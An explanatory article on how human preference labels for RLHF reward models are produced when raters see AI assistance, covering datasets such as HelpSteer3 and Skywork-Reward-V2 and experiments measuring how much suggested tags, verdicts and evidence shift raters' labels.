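# Provenance of human preference labels made with AI assistance

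## How preference labels are made and where models enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where no program can check whether an answer is correct, as with a story or a piece of advice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, explains why the method relies on comparison. Paying people to write good answers is costly, and a written answer carries no information about how it compares with another. Having people judge answers that a model has already produced is easier, faster and cheaper.

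A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater found better. A rater is a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge model answers. The developer uses many labels to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then uses those scores to train another model. Raters may also see output from a separate model while they judge, and the stored label seldom shows whether they did.

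### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. NVIDIA's data collection is a partial exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons, so readers can follow one comparison from start to finish.

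The prompt comes from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Two models from a pool of 17 each write an answer. Three to five raters then assess the item independently. They must first set aside items that nobody should rate, such as prompts that contain personal data or ask for medical advice. If the item passes, the rater scores each answer on five qualities, explains the helpfulness scores in a few sentences, and then compares the two answers on a scale with no zero, from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not use a language model.

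What the labels mean depends a good deal on the instructions given to raters. NVIDIA told raters of computer code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code items then scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests only correctness and on which random guessing would score about 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect the instructions caused the low score.

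NVIDIA then combines the raters' scores by keeping the three that agree most, averaging them and rounding the result. If five raters enter −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the rule keeps −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67, so the stored label is −2, meaning "the first answer is better". This discards the scores of the two raters who preferred the second answer. The published data omits them too, since NVIDIA lists its contents as the domain, the language, the conversation, the two answers, the overall score and at most three individual scores with short reasons. NVIDIA removes the whole item if the three closest scores differ by more than two points, or if any rater found neither answer valid. Items that average out to a tie stay in the release, but NVIDIA does not train reward models on them.

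Most reward models learn from such labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives to answer A. Then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 0.2, exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, and 1/(1 + 0.82) is about 0.55, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A 55% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula also works in reverse. If raters choose A in 55 of 100 judgments, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

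For each label, training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen answer, as Lambert sets out. If the model scores A 0.2 higher than B, the penalty is 0.60 for a label favoring A and 0.80 for a label favoring B. The first label widens the gap with a force of 0.45, and the second narrows it with a force of 0.55. Each force is one minus the probability the model gave to the chosen answer. Developers often discard the strength of the preference at this point and keep only which answer was chosen, though Wang and colleagues used a scaled version of the penalty. Neither version has a term for how the rater reached the choice, so a label made after ten minutes of reading has the same effect as one made by clicking once on a model's proposal.

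In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, so they still depend on the labels.

### Why laboratories want help with rating

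Choosing between two answers may be easier than writing one, but the labeler still has to be able to tell which is better. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which would take expert lawyers so much time to verify that even one label would be prohibitively expensive. If a second model searches the contract for flaws, a lawyer can read the few lines it picks out and decide whether they contain a real flaw.

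Google DeepMind calls this line of work amplified oversight. Its stated aim is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Shah and colleagues (2025) describe two arrangements that could be built now. In one, raters get help from a model, such as a critique of the answer they are judging. In the other, people and models label separately, and their labels are either combined or each item is assigned in advance to one or the other. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call these rater assistance and hybridization, and tried both on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. In what follows, an assistant model is the model whose output a rater sees or consults while judging, and an assisted label is one that a rater entered with such output available. Shah and colleagues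 also warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant model, which would leave little point in having the rater.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) give the same motive in stronger terms in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They write that people must evaluate longer and more complex outputs with every new model generation, and that the human is fast becoming the weak link. On 3,957 safety-related questions, they found that panels of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Only the panel was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the model on 15.5%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. Nobody has a method that comes near this ceiling, but it explains why laboratories would rather combine people and models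 than pick one.

Besides the difficulty of judging answers, the scarcity and limited speed of expert raters create pressure to use models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, while raters with the expertise to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, address tasks that an expert can still judge well, but not as fast as a model in training produces attempts.

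It is hard to say how far the leading laboratories have acted on any of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols (the older and broader name for this family of methods) in production. This is only weak evidence that none do, because laboratories publish so little about their labels. Lambert reports that even the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. But Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models.

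### The points where a model can enter

A model can contribute to a label at seven points.

1. Writing the instructions or criteria. Ye and Benton had a strong model write a grading rubric from a sample of answers and of earlier grades. Their rubric went to a reward model, but a developer could hand the same text to raters. As the code example above suggests, whoever writes the criteria has a say in every label made under them.

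2. Gathering evidence. The assistant model that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web and selects quotations that bear on each claim. A rater who sees only the quotations still has to reach a verdict.

3. Writing a critique. Here the model points out mistakes in the answer under review, as OpenAI's CriticGPT does for computer code. A critique leaves the verdict open in form, although a list of one answer's faults leans toward the other answer.

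4. Suggesting a verdict. A suggestion is the assistant model's own verdict, shown to the rater. Jain and colleagues could display their model's rating together with a confidence figure, which they obtained by running the model 50 times and counting how many of the usable runs agreed. Shi and colleagues tried a softer form. Their raters saw up to three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order and without the model's confidence, so that the leading candidate would exert less pull.

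5. Pre-filling the verdict. In another arrangement that Shi and colleagues tested, the model divides the task into parts, fills in those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the rater, who can edit everything. On one set of factual questions the model filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank, so raters mostly reviewed answers that were already there. With a suggestion, the rater has to act in order to agree. With a pre-filled verdict, the rater has to act in order to disagree.

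6. Choosing which items a person sees. Jain and colleagues accepted their model's rating wherever its confidence exceeded 0.62 and sent the remainder to people, which came to 280 of 1,918 items. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) proposes a milder version, in which AI ratings decide how many raters a prompt needs. Every human label in such a dataset can be free of assistance while a model has still determined what the human labels are about.

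7. Correcting or discarding labels afterwards. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, a model scored answers to the open-ended questions, the developers picked pairs with a clear gap in score, and people with legal knowledge then checked each preference. The developers kept only the pairs on which the person agreed with the automatic verdict. Agreement between people and machine in the finished set is therefore complete by construction, and says nothing about how often they agreed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a second stage of filtering in which two reward models select data at scale with no further human supervision.

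Models can affect a single label at several stages. A model might select an item because its prediction was uncertain, find evidence for the rater to read, and offer a suggestion, and a filter might then discard the rater's label. A rater might also consult a chatbot against the rules. Wang and colleagues report that both companies that supplied their raters took measures to prevent this.

### Provenance and its uses

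The provenance of a label is the record of who or what contributed to it, when, and with what tools, and of what anyone did to it afterwards. For the −2 in the example above, a full provenance would include all five original scores, the version of the instructions, any web searches, and the rule that removed two of the raters. The −2 alone contains none of this information. Three things people want to do with preference data depend on having this record.

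Auditing preference labels means checking that they were made the way their makers describe and that they are fit for their purpose. Developers commonly test a reward model by measuring its agreement with human labels held back from training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about raters who work under sustained strain, points out that this test cannot detect the raters' bias if the same affected raters made the held-back labels, because the bias is then in both sets. Much the same argument applies to AI assistance. If an assistant model has moved the training and test labels in the same direction, the reward model will pass the test, and an auditor can find the problem only by knowing which labels were made with assistance.

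When a reward model gives high scores to confident nonsense, an engineer who wants to repair it needs to find the labels that trained it to do so and check whether the same assistant model helped produce them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that when a model judges the comparisons, peculiarities of its own answers can enter the labels and pass to the model trained on them. As models take over more of the judging, such faults may spread from model to model and become harder to trace.

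A developer who says that a model reflects what people prefer is making a claim about where the labels came from, but a dataset's columns look the same whether people decided each comparison or only confirmed a model's choice. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier datasets labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4 inherit its errors and its known bias toward its own answers, and that OpenAI's terms of use can limit their commercial use. Those datasets disclose that GPT-4 did the judging. A buyer of labels from raters who could see GPT-4's verdicts would have the same reasons to ask about bias and terms of use, but would not know to do so without a record of how the labels were made.

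## What makes a label human, assisted or machine-made

People call a preference label human for three reasons: a person entered it, a person is responsible for it, or a person's judgment determined it. All three hold when a rater compares two answers without help, picks one and takes responsibility for the choice, so there is no need to distinguish them. The distinction matters when a model takes part, because any one of the three can then hold without the others.

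### Three senses of "human label"

Entry concerns only the final action, so a person entered the label if a person clicked the button. Entry is easy to prove because software can store an account name with each click, but it is little evidence of how the label was chosen. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and enters whichever one it picks has still entered the label.

The person responsible for a label is the one who has to explain or correct it if it turns out to be wrong. That person need not have entered the label. A lawyer who checks ten of a hundred machine-made labels and signs off the batch may be answerable for all hundred, despite having entered none of them. Contracts and instructions determine responsibility, so a developer can assign it by writing a rule. The rule may make raters more careful, but it doesn't show how a rater reached a particular choice.

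Judgment concerns what determined the choice between the two answers. Anyone who wants to know what a reward model has learned from needs to know this. Judgment is the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on what the rater would have done in other circumstances.

*Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, places rating work on a spectrum from people labeling alone, to people labeling with AI support such as a shortlist of tags for an image, to people checking labels that AI has produced, to AI doing everything. The spectrum sorts labels by who does which part of the work, but it does not settle whose judgment decided them, since one rater may examine a shortlist closely and another may take the first item. The piece also raises the question of whether the people who commission labels need to know that raters used AI, or whether only the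 quality of the labels matters. Quality may be enough when the label records whether a photograph shows a dog, because the buyer can check it, but a buyer who commissions a preference between two stories is paying for the rater's own judgment.

### Influence and the label the rater did not give

Let Y(1) be the label a rater gives with assistance, and Y(0) the label the same rater would have given the same pair without it. The influence of the assistance is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). On NVIDIA's scale from −3 to +3, if a rater would have entered −1 alone but enters +2 after reading a critique, the influence is +3. If developers record only which answer the rater chose, we can write 1 for A and 0 for B, and the influence is then 1, 0 or −1.

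Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses them to design tests of whether AI recommendations improve human decisions. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives a matching definition of cause: the AI caused a decision if the decision would have been different without the AI on that occasion. In one of its examples, the AI caused a clinician's error because she missed a cancer while using it that she would have found alone. Separating such errors from those the clinician would have made anyway requires knowing which patients have cancer. Identifying influence doesn't require knowing the correct answer, which suits preference labels, since there may be no correct answer to which of two poems is better.

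A rater judges a pair either with the assistant model's output or without it, so nobody can observe both values for a single label. Asking the rater again does not recover the missing value, because a rater who has read a critique already knows what it said, and one who judged alone first may stick to that choice out of consistency when the critique arrives. Raters may also contradict themselves when they judge a pair twice without help, so part of any difference would be noise.

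A developer can estimate the average influence of assistance by randomly choosing which pairs raters judge with it, then comparing the average labels in the two groups. Several experiments have measured the influence in this way or a similar one. The average does not show how many labels changed, because changes toward A and changes toward B cancel out.

A log of the model's suggestions is of limited help in classifying a label. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) considers a person who may receive a recommendation for one option, for the other, or for neither. The person can choose either option in each of these three situations, so there are eight possible patterns of choice. These fall into four types, shown here for a rater choosing between A and B.

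| How the rater responds | Choices when the model suggests A / suggests nothing / suggests B |
|---|---|
| Ignores suggestions | A / A / A, or B / B / B |
| Follows suggestions | A / A / B, or A / B / B |
| Opposes suggestions | B / A / A, or B / B / A |
| Switches whenever there is a suggestion | A / B / A, or B / A / B |

If the log shows that the model suggested A and the rater chose A, four of the eight patterns fit. In two of them the rater would have chosen A without the suggestion, and in the other two the rater would have chosen B. If the rater chose B despite the suggestion, four patterns fit again, and in two of those the suggestion also changed the rater's choice. The patterns are surely not equally common, since few raters are likely to oppose suggestions habitually, but measuring how common each one is requires an experiment.

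The definition also needs to specify what "without assistance" means. It could mean without the suggested verdict, without any language model, or without a search engine as well, and Y(0) may differ between them. The definition covers only one occasion at a time. A rater who has read a thousand critiques may have learned to look for the faults the model tends to flag, and may keep doing so when judging pairs alone, in which case their Y(0) already reflects the model's influence.

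### Hard cases

If a rater reads a suggestion of A, agrees with it, and would have chosen A without it, the suggestion had no influence and the label is human in all three senses. But the agreement shouldn't count as a second opinion if the rater would have accepted a suggestion of B just as readily. In that case, seeing the rater agree tells an observer nothing about the answers beyond what the model's suggestion already did.

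A rater who overrules the model's suggestion may still have been influenced by it. Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a legal question and, without help, would have picked A because it reads better. The model also suggests A, saying that B cites a case that does not exist. The rater looks up the case, finds that it does exist and that A misstates the law, and picks B. The log shows that the rater rejected the suggestion, but without the model the label would have been A. The model's reasons can also change a rating without changing which answer the rater chooses, for example from −3 to −1. That 2-point shift on the full scale is lost if the developer keeps only the chosen answer.

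A rater comparing two explanations of a mortgage might ask a chatbot what "amortization" means and then judge the answers without further help. The resulting label is assisted, because the rater had a model's output available, though most people would call the judgment the rater's own. The label may also show influence, because a rater who had to guess the meaning might have picked the other answer. The influence is probably zero compared with using a dictionary, which could have had the same effect, but it may not be zero compared with having no help. NVIDIA avoids this question by regulating tools, allowing search engines and forbidding language models. Its rule is easier to state and enforce than one about influence, but it would forbid the harmless question about amortization and allow a rater to copy a verdict from a web page.

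Sometimes a person judges a pair of answers without AI help, and a reward model later determines whether the label stays in the dataset. Each remaining label is entirely human, since no model influenced the rater, but the filtering can change the overall preference in the dataset. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer the longer of two answers and 40 prefer the shorter, and that a filter deletes 30 of the 40 because a reward model scores the longer answer higher. The remaining labels favor the longer answer by 60 to 10, or 86%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores rises from 0.4 to 1.8. A reward model trained on these labels therefore learns a much stronger preference for the longer answer than the raters had.

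In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reversed labels instead of deleting them. Before testing a method for mixing human and model labels, they trained a reward model on each of two public sets of human preferences and reversed the labels that conflicted with its scores. They reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 20% in a set on summaries of Reddit posts. They did this because earlier work had found many errors in both sets, and they used the altered labels as the ground truth for all their experiments. On HH-RLHF, a model trained on the altered labels beat a baseline in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% for a model trained on the originals, though the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if a reversed label is more accurate, it records the opposite of what the rater chose, so it is hard to call it a human label.

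A developer can also show a model several pairs that people have judged and have it judge a new pair in the same way. No rater judged the new pair, so there is no Y(0) to compare with, and the label is machine-made. Human judgment may still have affected it. The developer could test this by reversing the labels on the examples and checking whether the model's choice changes. The label could fairly be described as "machine-made with human guidance", provided this isn't shortened to "human".

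### Gold and silver labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork AI used both assisted raters and models that copy human examples to train a family of reward models. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The paper calls a label "gold" if a person verified it and "silver" if it was assigned by models that were given gold examples.

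In the first stage, models describe each pair before a person judges it. The models name the type of task, estimate how objective and controversial the choice is, list the qualities a user would want, and write a guideline for judging that pair. Raters use these descriptions to reach a verdict, and they also correct the descriptions. Their verdicts become the gold labels.

The team then trains a reward model on silver labels and tests it on gold ones. For each gold pair, it searches the unverified pool for similar pairs, taking more where the reward model did badly. It retrieves eight pairs if the reward model gave the raters' chosen answer a probability p of 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher. For a correct prediction with p = 0.7, it retrieves three. Several models label the new pairs, each with up to eight similar gold examples in its instructions, and the team combines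 their votes into silver labels. It ran this cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs.

Raters may consult search engines and leading chatbots, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They must use a search engine to check facts, and they have a model run code to see whether it works. The protocol strictly prohibits full reliance on models, and raters remain responsible for the final judgment. On that basis, the team writes, "we still consider this process 'human annotation.'" In the abstracts of both this version and the conference version, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the team mentions only that humans "provide verified annotations".

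This defends the word "human" on the grounds that a person entered the labels and is responsible for them. It leaves open whose judgment determined the labels, and a ban on full reliance on AI does little to settle that. A rater could consult a chatbot about every pair, read its reasons, agree with it 95% of the time and arguably still comply. Wang and colleagues also describe their NVIDIA dataset as human-annotated, so the same phrase is used whether the rules forbid language models or invite raters to use them.

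Raters sometimes received AI help without asking for it. To save time, the team had models mark the answers in objective pairs as correct or incorrect before the raters began, so that raters no longer had to consult a chatbot themselves. The rater "still reads the response in general", according to the paper. Such a mark is effectively a suggestion, and even raters who would never have asked for one see it.

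Skywork's team acknowledges that most projects ask raters for their own preferences, whereas its raters follow set criteria for each pair, which may leave out minority preferences. Models drafted those criteria, so even a careful rater is applying a standard that a model wrote. The drafts were apparently good, since raters who checked a sample of 500 gave the guidelines an average of 4.03 out of 5.

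To test which parts of the human work mattered, the team ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. The same raters labeled three different sets of pairs under three arrangements, and the team trained a reward model on each resulting set of labels. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks.

| What raters had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
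|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with model-written criteria | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The full protocol added eight times as much as plain human judgment. The smallest gain may not be real, because reward models the team had trained beforehand on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 2.1 points added by the last step are too many to explain this way, but that step combined several tools, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from chatbots and how much from search engines.

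In a separate comparison, filtering by models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The team concludes that human curation is crucial to data quality, which is fair if "human curation" means people working with models and search engines. The result is not evidence for unaided human judgment, which contributed 0.4 points in the ablation. As the team notes, automatic or synthetic methods produced most of the benchmarks' labels, so a higher score may partly reflect closer agreement with other models.

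A further test compared several ways of relabeling the gold pairs. Raters without language-model tools matched the original gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Models guided by human work and by retrieved gold examples matched them on 93% and 84%. Skywork's team takes this to mean that the combined method outperforms people alone. But the raters who made the gold labels had been free to use language-model tools, so the comparison favors methods that use them too. Two raters can also disagree with no model involved, so the 19% and 24% of pairs on which unaided raters disagreed with the gold labels don't measure how much the tools influenced those labels.

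The second stage handles the tens of millions of pairs left in the pool. These already have labels from their original sources, and the team had moved all the pairs with human labels into the first stage. If the best reward model so far prefers the same answer as the existing label, the label stays. If not, a group of models judges the pair again. As another filter, the team trains a separate "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and keeps labels that agree with both this model and either the judging models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check with no new labeling. When people reviewed samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filters kept and 92% of those the filters reversed, so the filters seem to track human opinion well. But no person judged these pairs during the second stage, so human judgment reached them only through reward models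 and examples, and chatbots may have shaped that judgment.

People verified only a small share of the pairs. The paper puts the number at 500,000 at most, which would be about 2% of the final 26 million. It also reports that fewer than 20 raters together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, which would total about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than 0.5%.

### Splitting pairs between people and models

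A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by assigning each pair to either a person or a model. Human raters then work without AI assistance, so whoever enters a label also made the judgment, and a single column in the dataset can record where each label came from.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI divided labeling between people and GPT-4. The institute built MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 pairs of answers labeled by both people and GPT-4. The researchers used it to make many datasets with different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels, trained a reward model on each, and recorded its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They then fitted a formula that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs that went to people, using features such as prompt length and the similarity of the two answers. They could use the formula to compare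 many mixtures without training a model on each.

The best mixture of human and AI labels for MultiPref used human labels for about 37% of pairs and beat using human labels for every pair. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. Some of the mixture's advantage may come from the test, RewardBench. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 determined the correct answers to some of its harder chat prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

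In MultiPref, anyone can compare the two labels on the same pair. A mixed dataset keeps only one of them, and if its publisher drops the column for origin, a row picked at random has a 37% chance of being a human judgment, with no reliable way to tell. Even with that column, a difference between the human and machine labels might reflect the prompts instead of the judges, because people and GPT-4 were given different kinds of prompts. Merging datasets also loses information about where labels came from, as Wang and colleagues' table of preference datasets shows. The table marks each dataset as labeled by people, models or both, and has no mark for people working with a model's help. An earlier Skywork dataset, which combines sets labeled by people with sets labeled by models, is marked as both. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started from a version of that dataset.

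The method that Xu and colleagues tested goes further and replaces the human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the reward model firmly prefers the answer that GPT-4o rejected, and the method reverses those labels without human review. People judge the pairs ranked just above these, and the next round of training includes each of their labels four times to give it more weight.

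With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, about 9,700 pairs, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised it about a sixteenth as much. The human labels and the labels used to measure accuracy both came from the ground truth in which a reward model had already reversed many of the raters' choices. The figures therefore measure how well the method recovers those edited labels, and only indirectly how well it recovers what the raters chose.

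At the end, the final reward model relabels the entire dataset, including the rows that people had judged. An accurate origin column would therefore read "reward model" in every row. The 9,700 human labels affect the finished dataset only through the reward model trained on them.

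## How far a model's output moves a rater's label

Two large experiments from 2025 varied the form of assistance and measured its influence on raters. Raters tagged quotations by theme in one experiment and checked facts in the other. They did not choose the better of two answers in either, so both experiments are indirect evidence about preference labels. The few experiments on preferences are smaller and tested things other than a suggested verdict.

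### Suggested tags for quotations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 raters for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). The raters produced more than 7,000 annotations, each being one rater's tags for one quotation. The main material was 200 quotations from conversations in New York in 2022 about community resources and COVID vaccines. Raters could apply any of 20 tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", or none. Five raters tagged each quotation without help. Other groups of five tagged the same quotations with GPT-4's suggested tags on the screen. One version listed them under "Suggested tags", another listed them under "Suggested tags from AI", and a third highlighted them in advance. No rater worked in more than one version.

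The researchers then asked what share of GPT-4's tags the raters had also applied.

| Raters who had to apply the tag | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three versions. Pre-highlighting produced the 38% in the bottom row. Telling raters that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, had a weaker but still large effect, with an overlap of 65% at the three-rater threshold.

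The raters in the first column had never seen GPT-4's tags, so 40% is the overlap that arises when people and GPT-4 tag the quotations separately. The other 41 to 47 points are an estimate of the suggestions' influence. This influence does not necessarily mean the labels are wrong, since a rater with 20 tags to consider can easily miss one that fits, and a suggestion may be a useful reminder. But unassisted raters applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotations, and raters who read GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19, so anyone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have reached different conclusions from the two sets of tags.

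A supervisor looking for hurried or careless work would have seen little sign of this. Raters failed about 12% of the questions that checked their understanding, with no significant difference between versions. Unassisted raters spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation, compared with 66 seconds for raters given pre-highlighted tags and 78 or 79 for those given tags listed as text. Some of the extra time may have gone to a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters with suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

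### Answer keys and agreement between raters

People often use human labels as an answer key for testing models. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against two keys, one from unassisted raters and one from raters who had read its suggestions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's tags that are in the key with the share of the key's tags that the model found. For a single tag, it works out as

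F1 = 2 × (quotations tagged by both) / (quotations tagged by the model + quotations tagged in the key)

Suppose a model applies a tag to 20 quotations and unassisted raters apply it to 10, with 8 in common. Scored against the raters' labels, the model's F1 is 16/30, or 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. If raters who see the model's suggestions accept eight more of them, they will have tagged 18 quotations, with 16 in common. F1 then rises to 32/38, or 0.84, even though the model is no better.

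In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the answer key made without AI assistance and 0.79 against the one made with it, although GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons. Its F1 for one tag, on trust in community organizations, rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from raters who had reviewed Llama's own suggestions.

Testing a different model from the one that made the suggestions may not prevent inflated scores. Llama scored 0.44 against unassisted raters but 0.62 against GPT-4's tags, so the two models resemble each other more than either resembles the raters. Labels influenced by GPT-4 would probably raise Llama's score too. Assisted preference labels could likewise inflate a reward model's score.

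Assistance also distorts agreement between raters, which developers commonly treat as a sign of quality. Suppose that 60% of raters would choose answer A over answer B without help. Two raters picked at random then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Suppose instead that each rater has a 50% chance of accepting the model's suggestion and otherwise chooses as they would without help. If the model suggests A, 80% of raters choose A and two raters agree 68% of the time. If it suggests B, 70% choose B and two raters agree 58% of the time. Agreement rises in both cases, even though suggesting B changes the majority's choice from A to B.

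The usual statistics do not correct for this. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which it estimates from the overall frequency of each label. Over many pairs like the one above, with the model suggesting A for half and B for the rest, alpha would rise from 0 to about 0.25. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that high agreement between raters who saw the same suggestions is reassuring only if the suggestions are more correct than the raters' own judgments, which is hard to establish for a subjective task. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with earlier studies that reported good results from pre-filled labels.

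This also affects rules that filter labels by agreement. NVIDIA's rule, for example, drops items on which raters differ too much. If a developer applied it to labels from raters who had all read the same suggestion, it would keep more items, including some on which the suggestion was wrong.

### One assistant model shown in nine ways

Unlike Schroeder's experiment, the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a correct answer for every item. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model, and careful raters had already established which were accurate. The researchers could therefore test for over-reliance, which means following the assistant model when it is wrong and the rater would have done better unaided.

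The study focused on the 280 sentences about which its model was least confident. The model was right on only 60.5% of these, so raters had good reason not to defer to it. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters took part. One group worked unaided and was right 69.3% of the time. Eight groups saw different parts of the model's output: its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict, or its confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which set two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

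Of the nine forms of assistance, only search results with evidence clearly improved raters' accuracy, to 73.3%. Splitting the sentences by whether the model's verdict was right shows why the other forms did not. The table compares seven of the nine forms with unaided raters and counts only statistically significant differences.

| What raters saw | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
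|---|---|---|
| Search results | No difference | No difference |
| Search results and evidence | Better | No difference |
| Verdict alone | Better | No difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Debate | No difference | No difference |

When the model was right, raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. They lost this benefit by following the model when it was wrong, even though the interface had warned them in several places that the output could be misleading. Seeing only a verdict also lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, but the drop could have been due to chance. With groups of this size, that result is weak evidence that showing only a verdict is safe.

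Raters who saw the model's evidence did not over-rely on it. Where the model was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and where it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations were sometimes useful even when the model had misjudged what they showed. The model still influenced the labels, because it chose what these raters read, and at least eight in every hundred ratings had to change for accuracy to rise by eight points where the model was right.

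Debate neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored so much text. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reported slightly better results with a similar idea. Raters answered hard two-option questions after talking to a GPT-4 model that they knew to be right most of the time. Reading arguments for both options beforehand made raters more accurate where the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

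*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise between showing raters a model's single verdict and showing them none. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the model had low confidence, raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the 37.7% the model scored alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Raters therefore improved mainly by adopting the model's correct answers, so in cases like this a gain in accuracy is a sign that the model influenced the labels.

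### What "assisted: yes" leaves out

A dataset column that recorded only whether each rater had assistance would read "yes" for all nine assisted groups in the Google DeepMind experiment. It would not distinguish raters who read quotations and did better from raters who read a verdict with reasons and accepted it when it was wrong. The "gold" labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* have a similar problem, since its raters had several kinds of help.

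Recording the form of assistance would help, but the same form can have different effects at different times. Jain and colleagues ran a later wave with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences, search results and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered their odds of a correct rating by about 27% compared with no assistance, which would take a rater from 75% accuracy to about 69%. In the earlier wave, the good and bad effects of leading assistance had roughly cancelled out. As the raters improved, they had less to gain from a correct verdict and more to lose from a wrong one. Practice may not fully explain the change, since people who keep returning to a task may also be the ones who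 are good at it.

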